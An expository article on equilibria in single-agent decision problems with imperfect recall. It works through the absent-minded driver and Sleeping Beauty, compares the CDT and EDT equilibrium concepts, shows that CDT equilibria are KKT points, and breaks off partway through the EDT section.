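# Equilibria for a single agent with imperfect recall

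## Decisions with forgotten moves, and the absent-minded driver

An agent has *imperfect recall* if it loses information, including information about its own earlier moves. Such an agent can face the same situation several times without knowing it. Most of the standard theory of choice over time leaves these cases out because it relies on a plan that is best at the outset remaining best whenever the agent reconsiders it. This is true of agents that forget nothing, but it can fail for forgetful ones. Game theorists and philosophers have responded by adapting the idea of an equilibrium from games with many players. They take a plan as given, work out what the agent would believe while carrying it out, and ask whether the agent would then have a reason to act differently. If it would not, the plan is an equilibrium.

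Imperfect recall covers more than failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), whose *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* started most of the later discussion, point out that a driver may not realize he is at the seventeenth exit of a highway either because he has forgotten the sixteenth or because he cannot work out his position from what he does remember. They also describe an older reading, from the mathematician John Isbell, in which the "agent" is an organization whose members share one goal and act at different times on simple common instructions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, mention programs that have to delete private data after use, and copies of one program that run in many places without sharing information.

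### The tree model

The usual model is a tree. Play begins at the root and follows branches to an end point, which has a payoff. At every earlier point, either the agent chooses the next branch or chance does, with fixed probabilities. The agent's decision points fall into *information sets*, groups of points it cannot tell apart when it acts. All the points in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could tell them apart by its options. The agent knows the whole tree and always knows which information set it is in, but if that set holds several points, it can only form beliefs about which one it has reached.

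Piccione and Rubinstein define forgetting in terms of the agent's *experience* at each decision point, which is the sequence of information sets it has passed through, up to the current one, and the action it took at each earlier set. The agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience, so that it can reconstruct its past from its current information set. Otherwise its recall is imperfect. In one of their examples, the agent learns the outcome of a chance move, acts, and then reaches an information set where it no longer knows that outcome. In another, it chooses left or right and then has to choose again without knowing its first choice.

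*Absentmindedness* is a form of imperfect recall in which a single course of events passes through the same information set more than once, so the agent cannot tell whether it has already been in its present situation. Harold Kuhn, whose 1953 paper set out the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall, excluded this case. As Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, his definition of a game required that no course of play cross an information set twice. Isbell dropped the requirement in 1957 and called the wider class of games nonlinear. Steve Alpern studied them in 1988 under the name "repetitive games". The term now in use, "absentmindedness", comes from Piccione and Rubinstein.

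A pure plan names one action for each information set, and the agent takes that action at every visit. It cannot plan to act differently on its first and second visits, because it will not know which visit it is on, and Piccione and Rubinstein exclude any external device that would help it keep track. The agent could choose a pure plan by tossing a coin before setting out (a *mixed strategy*), but that only averages the payoffs of pure plans and so cannot beat the best of them. Mixed strategies also coordinate actions across information sets, which takes memory. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason for working with *behavioural strategies*, which fix the probability of each action at each information set. The agent draws afresh at every visit, always with the same probabilities. From here on, "plan" means a behavioural strategy,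 and a pure plan is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

The *ex ante utility* U of a plan is its expected payoff, computed before anything happens. Each end point contributes its payoff times the probabilities of all the moves that lead there, both the agent's and chance's, and U is the sum of these contributions. Since the chance probabilities are fixed, U is a polynomial in the plan's probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions the agent can make on one path. When a path crosses an information set twice, the probabilities for that set can be squared or multiplied by one another.

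*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that, conversely, any problem of maximizing a polynomial over probabilities of this kind is equivalent to some decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is therefore NP-hard in general (roughly, no known method is fast on every instance), which is a practical reason to study equilibria, in addition to the philosophical ones. The standard example needs only school algebra.

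### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he must leave the highway at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. Both intersections therefore belong to a single information set, and his plan is a single number p, the probability of continuing at an intersection.

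He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p. To get home he must continue once and then exit, which has probability p(1 − p), and he ends up at the motel with probability p². So

U(p) = 0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, and since the curve opens downwards, this is the maximum. Its value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

| Plan | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | U(p) |
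|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit, p = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin, p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Best plan, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Never exit, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best plan lands him in the disastrous area one night in three and gets him home only two nights in nine. It is still better than a certain night at the motel, and no pure plan gets him home. In a version with three intersections that Tewolde and colleagues use, only the third exit (payoff 10) and the end of the road (payoff 1) have nonzero payoffs. The expected payoff is then a cubic, 10p² − 9p³, which is largest at p = 20/27.

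It is odd that randomizing should help here. An agent with no opponent to outwit normally gains nothing from tossing coins: if one action is better it should take that one, and if two are equally good it may take either. Isbell showed in 1957 that the exception requires absentmindedness, and Piccione and Rubinstein supply a short proof. Suppose that no path crosses any information set twice, and hold the plan fixed everywhere except at one set. Each path then contains at most one choice from that set, so the expected payoff has the form

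constant + Σ b(a) · g(a),

where b(a) is the probability of action a at the set, and neither the constant nor the coefficients g(a) depend on those probabilities. The sum is a weighted average of the coefficients, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The agent loses nothing by putting all the probability on the action with the largest coefficient. Repeating this for one information set after another turns any plan into a pure plan that is at least as good.

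With absentmindedness, the expected payoff need not be linear in these probabilities, so the argument fails. Some path has the agent take different actions on two visits to the same information set. Suppose the end of that path has a payoff of 1 and every other end point has a payoff of 0. Every pure plan then earns 0, because it repeats the same action on each visit, while any plan that gives every action positive probability has a positive expected payoff. So for every absent-minded tree, there are payoffs that make randomizing strictly better, but this does not hold for all payoffs. If the motel is worth c instead of 1, the driver's utility is 4p − (4 − c)p². The best p is below 1 only when c is less than 2, so he should never exit if c is at least 2.

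### The plan seen from the road

The driver may want to abandon the plan he made in the bar when he reconsiders it at an intersection. This is clearest if he cannot randomize. His best plan is then never to exit, which has a payoff of 1. This plan takes him through both intersections, which look the same to him, so at either one he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each. He expects ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2 from exiting now and 1 from continuing. He would therefore rather exit, although his preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing, since he was certain in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

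Deciding to exit does not settle the matter either. If he believes he is a driver who exits, he must conclude that he is at the first intersection, since he would have exited there. But exiting there is worth 0, so he does better to continue. If he is instead a driver who continues, he may well be at the second intersection, and exiting looks attractive again.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two plausible principles conflict. One is that an agent that has chosen its best plan need not check it again unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximize its expected payoff given its current beliefs. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations differ between the planning stage and the moment of action, but deny that this creates a paradox or inconsistency. The case without randomization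 is also disputed. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply to critics that the puzzle arises there in full, and that nobody is entitled to assume the driver has a randomizing device. Having one would not necessarily remove the puzzle, because whether the driver would still want to follow p = 2/3 once on the road depends on what he believes about his position and what he thinks he is deciding.

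### Where am I, and how often?

The driver's "probability 1/2 that this is the first intersection" is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several indistinguishable points one is at. The example philosophers know best is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) describes in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. After each waking, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads? The argument for 1/2 is that she already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake, so waking has taught her nothing new. The argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow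 heads. Elga defends 1/3. He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and notes that the problem already appears among Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, where they give grounds for both answers and choose neither.

The two answers rest on two ways of measuring how a plan uses an information set, which Tewolde and colleagues define in their 2023 paper. The *reach probability* is the chance that play visits the set at least once. It is the sum of the probabilities of arriving at those points in the set that have no earlier point of the same set on their path. The *visit frequency* is the expected number of visits, so the sum runs over all the points in the set. Without absentmindedness the two are equal. The driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1 and the second with probability p, so the reach probability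 is 1 and the visit frequency is 1 + p. The visit frequency can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. It is 5/3 under his best plan and 2 if he never exits.

For Beauty the reach probability is 1, since she wakes at least once whatever the coin does, and the visit frequency is ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 3/2. Heads contributes one waking with probability 1/2. Dividing this 1/2 by the visit frequency gives heads a probability of 1/3, while dividing it by the reach probability gives 1/2. Each division extends to a general rule for beliefs at an information set, and it is disputed which rule a forgetful agent should follow. The driver's puzzle does not depend on settling that dispute, because if he never exits, both of the rules that Piccione and Rubinstein consider give each intersection a probability of 1/2, and exiting looks twice as good as continuing.

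### Plans that are best replies to themselves

The driver's beliefs about where he is depend on his plan. If he plans to exit at the first intersection, any intersection he reaches must be the first. If he plans never to exit, he is equally likely to be at either one. In ordinary decision theory, beliefs do not depend on plans in this way. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in Leonard Savage's theory, the classic account of choice under uncertainty, a state of the world holds independently of what the agent does. "I am at the second intersection" is not a state in this sense, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

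An agent with perfect recall also acts on beliefs about where it is, but those beliefs do not depend on its choice of plan in this way, because it remembers its own moves and is uncertain only about chance moves. It can find the best action at each of its last decisions and work backwards to the root. The driver cannot start this way, because he cannot choose his action at the second intersection separately from his action at the first.

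We can test whether a candidate plan is consistent with itself. We work out the beliefs that an agent following the plan would hold at each information set, then find which actions are best given those beliefs, assuming the agent follows the plan wherever it is not reconsidering. The plan passes if its own behaviour is among the best, which makes it a best reply to itself. Mathematicians call such a plan a *fixed point*, because the step from plans to best replies can lead back to the same plan. The idea is close to that of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others, except that here the other players are the same agent at other moments.

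Without a randomizing device, the driver has no fixed point, meaning no plan that is a best reply to itself. Under the calculation in which exiting was worth 2, the best reply to "never exit" is to exit, and the best reply to "always exit" is to continue. Any plan that is a best reply to itself must therefore involve some randomizing.

The driver arrived at 2 by assuming that if this is the second intersection, he continued at the first, whatever he does now. If exiting here instead meant exiting at every intersection, he would never get past the first one, so exiting would be worth 0 and "never exit" would again be the better of the two pure plans. With perfect recall, an agent that considers one change at a time approves the same plans as an agent that reconsiders its whole future, because a plan is best as long as no change at any single information set would improve it once the agent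 gets there.

When the agent forgets, the difference matters, and much of the disagreement since 1997 has been about it. The question is what a forgetful agent controls when it stops to reconsider: the move it is about to make, that move and the later ones, or every move it makes in situations that look the same to it. In 1997, *Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's article with a set of replies. In their closing paper, Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies by whether they allow a planning stage before play begins and whether the agent, when it acts, can also decide its later moves. Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that the driver decides only his move at the intersection where he is, which leads to what is now called the CDT equilibrium. Barton Lipman describes a driver who picks a plan for this intersection and any that follow. Others have since let the choice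 cover earlier visits as well.

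## Changing one action while the plan stands everywhere else

On the narrowest view, a forgetful agent controls only the move it is about to make. Everything else it does, including on other visits to the same information set, follows the plan. A plan passes the test if no single change of this kind looks better than following the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan that passes this test "modified multiself consistent", Aumann and colleagues call it "action-optimal", and Tewolde and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, call it a (CDT,GT)-equilibrium. GT stands for generalized thirding and CDT for causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an act by its effects. Exiting at one intersection does not cause the driver to exit at the other, so a causal reasoner holds the plan at the other intersection fixed.

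The oldest name comes from economics. Since Robert Strotz's work in 1956, economists have modelled a person whose preferences shift over time as a series of "selves", each of which chooses for its own moment and takes the others' choices as given. This method can be applied to a tree by giving each information set its own player and giving every player the agent's payoffs. With perfect recall this makes no substantive difference, but with absentmindedness it is unclear what a self is, because play can reach the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein's modification gives each visit its own self. The acting self assumes that its "twin-self" will follow the plan if it has to move, whatever the acting self does now. The twins randomize identically as long as both follow the plan, but a self considering a deviation assumes that only its own action changes.

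### The test, step by step

The test applies to a plan x and an information set I that play reaches with positive probability under x. Let x(a | I) be the probability of action a at I, and let P(h) be the probability that play passes through the decision point h. Taking a at h moves play to the next point, ha. Let U(x | ha) be the expected payoff from ha onward if the agent follows x.

1. Hold x fixed.
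2. For each point h in I, compute P(h) by multiplying the probabilities of all the moves on the path to h, both the agent's and chance's.
3. Add these up to get the visit frequency, F(I) = Σ P(h).
4. Divide to get the agent's belief that it is at h, which is P(h)/F(I). This is generalized thirding.
5. For each action a and each point h, compute U(x | ha). The agent takes a at h this once and follows x at every later point, including later points in I.
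6. Average over the points to get the value of the action, V(a) = Σ [P(h)/F(I)] · U(x | ha).
7. Check that every action with positive probability at I has the highest value of all the actions there.

A plan that passes this test at every information set it reaches is a CDT equilibrium. In the calculation, the plan determines both how likely the agent is to have arrived at each point and what happens after the present move.

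Checking single actions is enough, because the value of a randomized action is the average of the values of the actions it mixes, so no mixture can beat the best of them. A mixture is among the best replies exactly when it uses only actions with the highest value. The definition places no condition on information sets that the plan never reaches, where F(I) is zero and the beliefs in step 4 are undefined.

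### The driver's calculation

If the driver continues with probability p, he visits 1 + p intersections on average. He therefore assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first intersection and p/(1 + p) to being at the second.

Exiting is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so

V(exit) = [1 · 0 + p · 4]/(1 + p) = 4p/(1 + p).

If he continues at the first intersection, he arrives at the second and follows his plan there, which is worth 4(1 − p) + 1 · p = 4 − 3p. If he continues at the second, he ends up at the motel, with a payoff of 1. So

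V(continue) = [1 · (4 − 3p) + p · 1]/(1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).

| p | Belief in first intersection | V(exit) | V(continue) | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | continue |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 | either |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | exit |

A plan with p strictly between 0 and 1 uses both actions, so it is a CDT equilibrium only if the two actions have equal value. That requires 4p = 4 − 2p, or p = 2/3. Neither pure plan is an equilibrium, because under each one the other action is better. The only CDT equilibrium is therefore p = 2/3, the plan he would have chosen in the bar.

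Each action is worth 8/5 at the intersection, while the same plan was worth 4/3 in the bar, because 8/5 is an average over visits to an intersection and 4/3 is an average over nights. He gets home or reaches the motel only on nights when he reaches both intersections, so those nights count twice in the average over visits, while nights in the disastrous area count once. The test compares actions at the same moment, so this difference does not affect the result.

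Another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples has two information sets. At the first, the agent chooses left or right. Right ends the game, while left brings the agent back to the same set, where it chooses again without knowing that this is its second visit. It then moves to the second set, where it no longer knows what it just chose, and chooses left or right a last time. Left three times yields 1, left followed by right twice yields 3, and every other path yields 0. If a and b are the probabilities of choosing left at the first and second sets, the ex ante utility is a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b). The best plan is pure: the agent always goes left and receives 1.

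Under this plan the agent is certain to visit the first set twice, so it gives each visit probability 1/2. On either visit, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. Right is worth 0 even on the second visit because the plan then has the agent go left at the other set, and the prize of 3 requires going right there. At the other set, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. The best plan passes this test at both sets.

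The plan would fail if the agent could revise its later choices too. Going right at the current set and again at the other is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 3 = 1.5, more than the 1 it gets by carrying on. Piccione and Rubinstein use the example to show that even a pure best plan can look worth abandoning partway through. Under the CDT test, this is not a reason to abandon the plan, because the improvement requires changes at two decision points and the agent can make only one.

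### Why an optimal plan always passes

In both examples the ex ante optimal plan is a CDT equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this always holds (their Proposition 3). The proof relates the value of a single deviation to the slope of the ex ante utility.

Suppose we raise the probability of action a by a small amount ε at every point of I and leave all other probabilities alone. The probabilities at I now add up to more than 1, but we can still evaluate U because it is a polynomial. Each end point contributes its payoff times the probabilities along its path. Wherever the path takes a at I, the factor x(a | I) becomes x(a | I) + ε. Multiplying out these products gives terms of different orders in ε.

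The terms without ε add up to the old utility, U(x). In a term with a single ε, the agent follows the plan up to some point h in I, takes a there because of the extra probability, and follows the plan afterwards. Summed over all the end points beyond h, these terms come to ε · P(h) · U(x | ha). All the remaining terms contain ε² or higher powers, because they describe paths on which the agent takes a at two or more visits because of the extra probability. Therefore

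U(after the change) = U(x) + ε · Σ P(h) · U(x | ha) + terms in ε² and higher.

The coefficient of ε is by definition the partial derivative of U with respect to x(a | I). It is also the sum from step 6 of the test before the division by the visit frequency. Hence, whenever play reaches I,

∂U/∂x(a | I) = F(I) · V(a).

If play never reaches I, every P(h) is zero and so is the derivative.

We can check the identity on the driver. If c and e are the probabilities of continuing and exiting, then U = 4ce + c². The derivatives are 4e + 2c = 4 − 2p with respect to c and 4c = 4p with respect to e. Dividing both by the visit frequency, 1 + p, gives the two values in the table.

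Now suppose that an optimal plan fails the test. Then at some information set I that play reaches, the plan uses an action a although another action a′ has a higher value. Move a small probability ε from a to a′ at every visit. To first order, utility changes by

ε · F(I) · [V(a′) − V(a)],

which is positive. The remaining terms are multiples of ε² or higher powers, so for small enough ε they cannot cancel the gain. The altered plan is then better than the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was optimal.

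For instance, the driver who tosses a fair coin has a visit frequency of 3/2, and continuing is worth 2/3 more to him than exiting. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 should gain him about 0.01 · 3/2 · 2/3 = 0.01. His utility rises from 1.25 to 1.2597, a gain of 0.0097. The missing 0.0003 is the second-order term, 3ε² with ε = 0.01, which comes from the cases where the change affects his action at both intersections.

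Because the agent cannot tell its visits apart, it can revise its plan only for all of them at once. In the CDT test, the action changes at only a single visit. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the identity connects these two kinds of change. The main effect of a small revision to the plan is the sum of the effects of single deviations, each weighted by the probability of reaching the point where it occurs. The test requires generalized thirding because of these weights. Piccione and Rubinstein note that under their alternative rule for beliefs, the driver's optimal plan fails this test.

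The proof requires an agent who can shift a small amount of probability between actions. A driver who cannot randomize cannot do this, so Aumann and colleagues' test can reject his best pure plan, "never exit".

The proof also assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. Board drops this assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a problem in which the best plan is not action-optimal. The example does not contradict Proposition 3, because Piccione and Rubinstein include the assumption in their definition of a decision problem. But it does mean that the result may not hold for an agent who confuses decision points in only one direction, such as a driver who always recognizes the first intersection but at the second cannot tell which one he has reached.

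### CDT equilibria as KKT points

Even a poor plan can satisfy the conditions, because the proof uses only the slope of U at the plan. Tewolde and colleagues identify exactly which plans satisfy them.

The ex ante problem is to maximize U when the probabilities at each information set must be non-negative and add up to 1. At a maximum inside the permitted region, no small move can raise U to first order. At a maximum on the boundary, where some actions have probability zero, U may still slope upwards in directions that the constraints forbid. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions cover both situations. In this problem, they require that for each information set I there is a number k(I) such that

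- ∂U/∂x(a | I) = k(I) for every action a that the plan uses at I, and
- ∂U/∂x(a | I) ≤ k(I) for every action a that it does not use.

If two actions in use had different derivatives, moving some probability to the one with the larger derivative would raise U. If an unused action had a larger derivative than the actions in use, giving it some probability would raise U. The conditions exclude both cases.

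At an information set that play reaches, we can replace each derivative in the KKT conditions by F(I) · V(a) and divide by F(I). The conditions then hold exactly when all the actions in use have the same value and no unused action has a higher one, which is step 7 of the CDT test. At a set that play never reaches, all the derivatives are zero, so the KKT conditions hold with k(I) = 0, and the equilibrium definition requires nothing there either. Hence a plan is a CDT equilibrium if and only if it is a KKT point of the ex ante problem (Tewolde et al. 2023, Theorem 1).

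In the driver's original problem, the equilibrium probability of continuing, p, is strictly between 0 and 1, but making the motel more attractive can move it to 1. If the motel is worth 3, his utility is 4p − p², which is still rising at p = 1, with slope 2, but he can't continue more often than always. In the test at p = 1, he gives each intersection probability 1/2, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 3. The plan passes because exiting, the action he never takes, is worth less. The slope is again the visit frequency times the difference in value, 2 · (3 − 2) = 2.

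*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses the link with derivatives to restate the definition. It assigns to a deviation from x(· | I) to a randomized action α the ex ante value

U(x) + Σ [α(a) − x(a | I)] · ∂U/∂x(a | I),

and calls x an equilibrium if no α makes this larger than U(x). The expression is the first-order Taylor approximation of U around the plan, which replaces the curve by its tangent. It is accurate for small changes and can be far off for large ones. At p = 1 in the original problem, with the motel worth 1, the tangent gives "always exit" a value of 1 + 2 = 3, although an agent that always exits receives 0. The tangent adds up what the driver would gain or lose by a single deviation at each intersection: a loss of 1 at the first and a gain of 3 at the second. He cannot make both changes and collect the sum, because exiting at the first intersection means that he never gets to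 the second.

The driver also could not have planned a single deviation while in the bar, because it requires him to act differently at two intersections he cannot tell apart. If he plans always to exit but continues once, at the first intersection, he exits at the second and gets home, with a payoff of 4. The test therefore compares plans with alternatives that were not available when the agent planned. Optimal plans still pass because, as the proof showed, whenever a single deviation is profitable, some small change to the plan would be profitable too.

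The two versions of the definition agree on exact equilibria but can differ on approximate ones. The 2023 paper allows an error of ε in the value per visit, while *Imperfect-Recall Games* allows it in the ex ante value. If the agent visits an information set once in a thousand plays, switching to an action that gains 10 per visit adds only 0.01 to the ex ante value, so a serious mistake at a rarely visited set may count as negligible under the ex ante version.

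### Existence and search

A CDT equilibrium always exists for a single agent that can randomize. The permitted plans form a closed and bounded set and U is continuous, so some plan maximizes U, and that plan is a CDT equilibrium by Proposition 3. Although the equilibrium is defined as a fixed point, this proof is simpler than most proofs that fixed points exist.

Games with several forgetful players need a different argument, because there is no single utility to maximize. Some of these games have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, but they all have a CDT equilibrium, a result that *Imperfect-Recall Games* credits to a 2019 paper by Lambert and colleagues.

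Tewolde and colleagues give a small single-agent problem whose payoffs and chance probabilities are easy to write down but whose CDT equilibria all involve irrational probabilities. A computer that works with fractions can therefore only approximate these equilibria. The KKT theorem suggests a way to do so, since many standard optimization methods search for KKT points by following the slope of a function. An agent could start from any plan and keep shifting probability towards the actions with higher values.

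Tewolde and colleagues (2026) compare such methods on 61 decision problems with imperfect recall. Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the best plan overall, finished only on tiny problems. Projected gradient descent, which takes steps along the slope and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it, handled much larger ones. A family of methods called *regret matching* was faster still, often by orders of magnitude, and found plans at least as good.

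For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the current plan, measured by the partial derivatives of U. It then plays the actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the driver starts at p = 1/2, the derivatives are 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting, and the plan averages 2.5. The totals are therefore +0.5 and −0.5, and the next plan is always to continue. There the derivatives are 2 for continuing and 4 for exiting, so the totals become 0.5 and 1.5, and p drops to 1/4. The next two values of p are about 0.73 and 0.66, so after four updates the method is close to 2/3.

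### What the driver decides at an intersection

These results show that a CDT equilibrium exists and that the best plan is one, but not that a driver at an intersection ought to consider only his present move. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that he ought to, and Piccione and Rubinstein quote their argument to answer it.

The argument has two premises. When the driver is at one intersection, he can determine what he does "only there, and not at the other intersection". The intersections also look the same to him, so whatever reasoning he goes through at one he must go through at the other, and he knows this. By the first premise, he chooses a probability q of continuing here while his probability p of continuing at the other intersection is given. With the beliefs that go with p, his expected payoff is

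[1 · q(4 − 3p) + p · (4 − 3q)]/(1 + p) = [4p + 4q − 6pq]/(1 + p).

The second premise requires that the q he chooses equal p, since he would have reasoned the same way at the other intersection. For fixed p, the expression is linear in q with slope (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). If p is below 2/3, he should continue for certain (q = 1), and if p is above 2/3, he should exit for certain (q = 0). In both cases q differs from p, which violates the second premise. Only at p = 2/3 is he indifferent, so he can choose q = 2/3 and satisfy the premise.

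The driver knows that his two decisions will match, but he does not think that his choice makes them match. If he used a single variable for both decisions, he would be choosing what happens at an intersection where he is not, which Aumann, Hart and Perry hold would take wizardry.

They accept that a test of this kind does not always lead to the best plan. But they answer that because the driver is absent-minded, he can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage, before he sets out. He chooses the best plan then, and at the intersection he finds no reason to depart from it. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a short companion paper, restates the main result: the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. They attribute the paradox to letting the driver at an intersection choose more than his action there.

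Piccione and Rubinstein are not persuaded that the modified multiself test is the only correct approach. They had presented the test themselves, with help from Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson, and they agree that it removes the inconsistency. But they call its central assumption, that the agent takes its behaviour on other visits to be fixed, one of two extremes. At the opposite extreme, the agent expects to adopt on later visits whatever rule it adopts now, which changes the result for the driver's plan. They find some intuitive appeal in both assumptions but think neither is valid in all cases.

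Aumann, Hart and Perry also complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to asking for a real-life example of the barber in the logical puzzle, who shaves exactly those people who never shave themselves. If a scenario may describe how the driver reasons, Piccione and Rubinstein have already given one. But if his reasoning must follow from assumptions chosen to be consistent, no scenario could show a paradox.

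That seems a fair answer to the demand for a scenario, but it does not refute the first premise. Nothing the driver does at the second intersection can change what he did at the first. It is harder to rule out that a decision at the first affects what he does at the second. He might hope that a decision made now will carry over to the next intersection, but he will have forgotten it by then. It is a separate and harder question whether it makes sense for him to imagine departing from the plan just once, when he knows that he reasons the same way at both intersections.

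### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the same plan by changing the model. He argues that decision problems can and should be set up so that no path crosses an information set more than once. He thinks this follows from the foundations of classical decision theory, and that the paradox arises only because the driver's problem violates them.

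Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. Either agent is equally likely to be placed at the first intersection, and the other acts at the second if play gets that far. Neither knows its position or controls the other. Each agent makes at most one decision on any path, so the model has no absentmindedness.

If both agents continue, play ends at the motel, and if both exit, it ends in the disastrous area. If one continues and the other exits, the result depends on who comes first. Half the time the agent who continues is first, the other then exits, and they get home for a payoff of 4. The other half of the time, the agent who exits is first and they receive 0, so the average payoff is 2.

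| | Other agent continues | Other agent exits |
|---|---|---|
| This agent continues | 1 | 2 |
| This agent exits | 2 | 0 |

Let one agent continue with probability q and the other with probability p. Their expected payoff is

½ · q(4 − 3p) + ½ · p(4 − 3q) = ½ · [4p + 4q − 6pq].

The expression in brackets also appears in Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation. An agent in Gilboa's game acts if it comes first, or if it comes second and the other agent has continued, so it acts with probability ½ + ½p = (1 + p)/2. By conditional probability, an agent that acts should therefore assign probability ½ divided by (1 + p)/2, or 1/(1 + p), to being first. This is the driver's belief under generalized thirding. If the agent never acts, the other must have exited at the first intersection, and the payoff is 0. The agent's whole expected payoff, ½ · [4p + 4q − 6pq], therefore comes from cases where it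 acts. Dividing by (1 + p)/2 gives its expected payoff given that it acts, which is the same as that of Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver. Gilboa thus gets the driver's beliefs and incentives from standard game theory, without a special rule for an agent that may visit the same place twice.

If the agents must behave alike, the game has one equilibrium. An agent is willing to randomize only if its two actions are equally good, which requires the other to continue with probability 2/3, so in equilibrium both do. Continuing then gives an expected payoff of ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · 2 = 4/3, and exiting gives ⅔ · 2 + ⅓ · 0 = 4/3. The driver's best plan has the same expected payoff.

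The game also has equilibria in which the agents behave differently. Suppose one always continues and the other always exits, which gives a payoff of 2. Neither wants to change, because the payoff would fall to 0 if the continuing agent exited and to 1 if the exiting agent continued. The driver's best plan is worth only 4/3. The agents do better because each keeps its identity wherever it is placed, so they can use their identities to divide the roles. The driver has no such identities. To play this equilibrium, he would have to continue at one intersection and exit at the other, so he would need to tell them apart.

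Piccione and Rubinstein cite this equilibrium in objecting to Gilboa, but their main objection is to his claim that the two-agent game is the correct description of the problem. They say the game excludes, by construction, the possibility that the driver controls what he does at a later intersection, which is the point in dispute. They also think the game fits neither the physical situation nor any reasonable way of perceiving it. They find it hard to believe that anyone on a highway would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to be called first, each taking the other's action as given.

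Their objection about control has merit, because a model in which the paradox cannot be stated does not show that the driver's reasoning was mistaken. The equilibrium worth 2 is a smaller problem. It arises only if the agents may follow different rules, and one can require them to follow the same rule because they represent a single driver who cannot tell the intersections apart. The definition of a CDT equilibrium includes this requirement, since a plan assigns one set of probabilities to each information set. For the driver, the CDT equilibria are exactly the symmetric equilibria of Gilboa's game.

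## Changing the action at the whole information set

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver knows that he reasons the same way at both intersections, yet he calculates what he would gain by departing from the plan at only one. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent instead judges an act by the outcome it should expect on learning that it performs the act, including anything the act is evidence of but does not cause. If the driver exits here, he learns that he exits at intersections that look like this one, so he should suppose that he exits at every such intersection, not just this one.

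If the driver supposes that he exits, he must also suppose that he is at the first intersection. The supposition changes his belief about where he is, so he does not have to believe that a decision at the second intersection can change what he did at the first.

The change also applies only to the points the agent cannot tell apart, and the agent expects to keep to the plan at its other information sets. Tewolde and colleagues combine this view with generalized double halving, and they call a plan that passes the resulting test an (EDT,GDH)-equilibrium, or EDT equilibrium for short.

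### Weighing whole courses of events

The test applies to a plan x and an information set I that play reaches with positive probability. Let α be any choice of probabilities for the actions at I, and let x[I→α] be the plan that uses α at every visit to I and agrees with x everywhere else. Let Q(I) be the reach probability of I, and let u(z) be the payoff at end point z.

1. Compute the probability P(z) of each end point under the changed plan x[I→α].
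2. Set aside the end points whose paths never visit I, because the agent knows that it is at I.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by Q(I). This is generalized double halving: each path keeps its ordinary probability, given at least one visit to I, however many visits it contains.
4. Average the payoffs with these weights to get W(α) = Σ [P(z)/Q(I)] · u(z).
5. Check that no α has a higher W than the plan's own probabilities at I.

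An EDT equilibrium passes this test at every information set it reaches. The probability Q(I) of reaching I is the same for every α, because what the agent does at I can't affect whether it gets there for the first time, but the visit frequency can change with α. The agent doesn't need to work out which visit it is on, because the payoff depends on the whole path and the agent behaves the same way on every visit.

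In the CDT test, the beliefs came from the original plan. Here they come from the changed one. For the driver, every path passes through the information set, so Q(I) = 1. If he considers continuing with probability q, then

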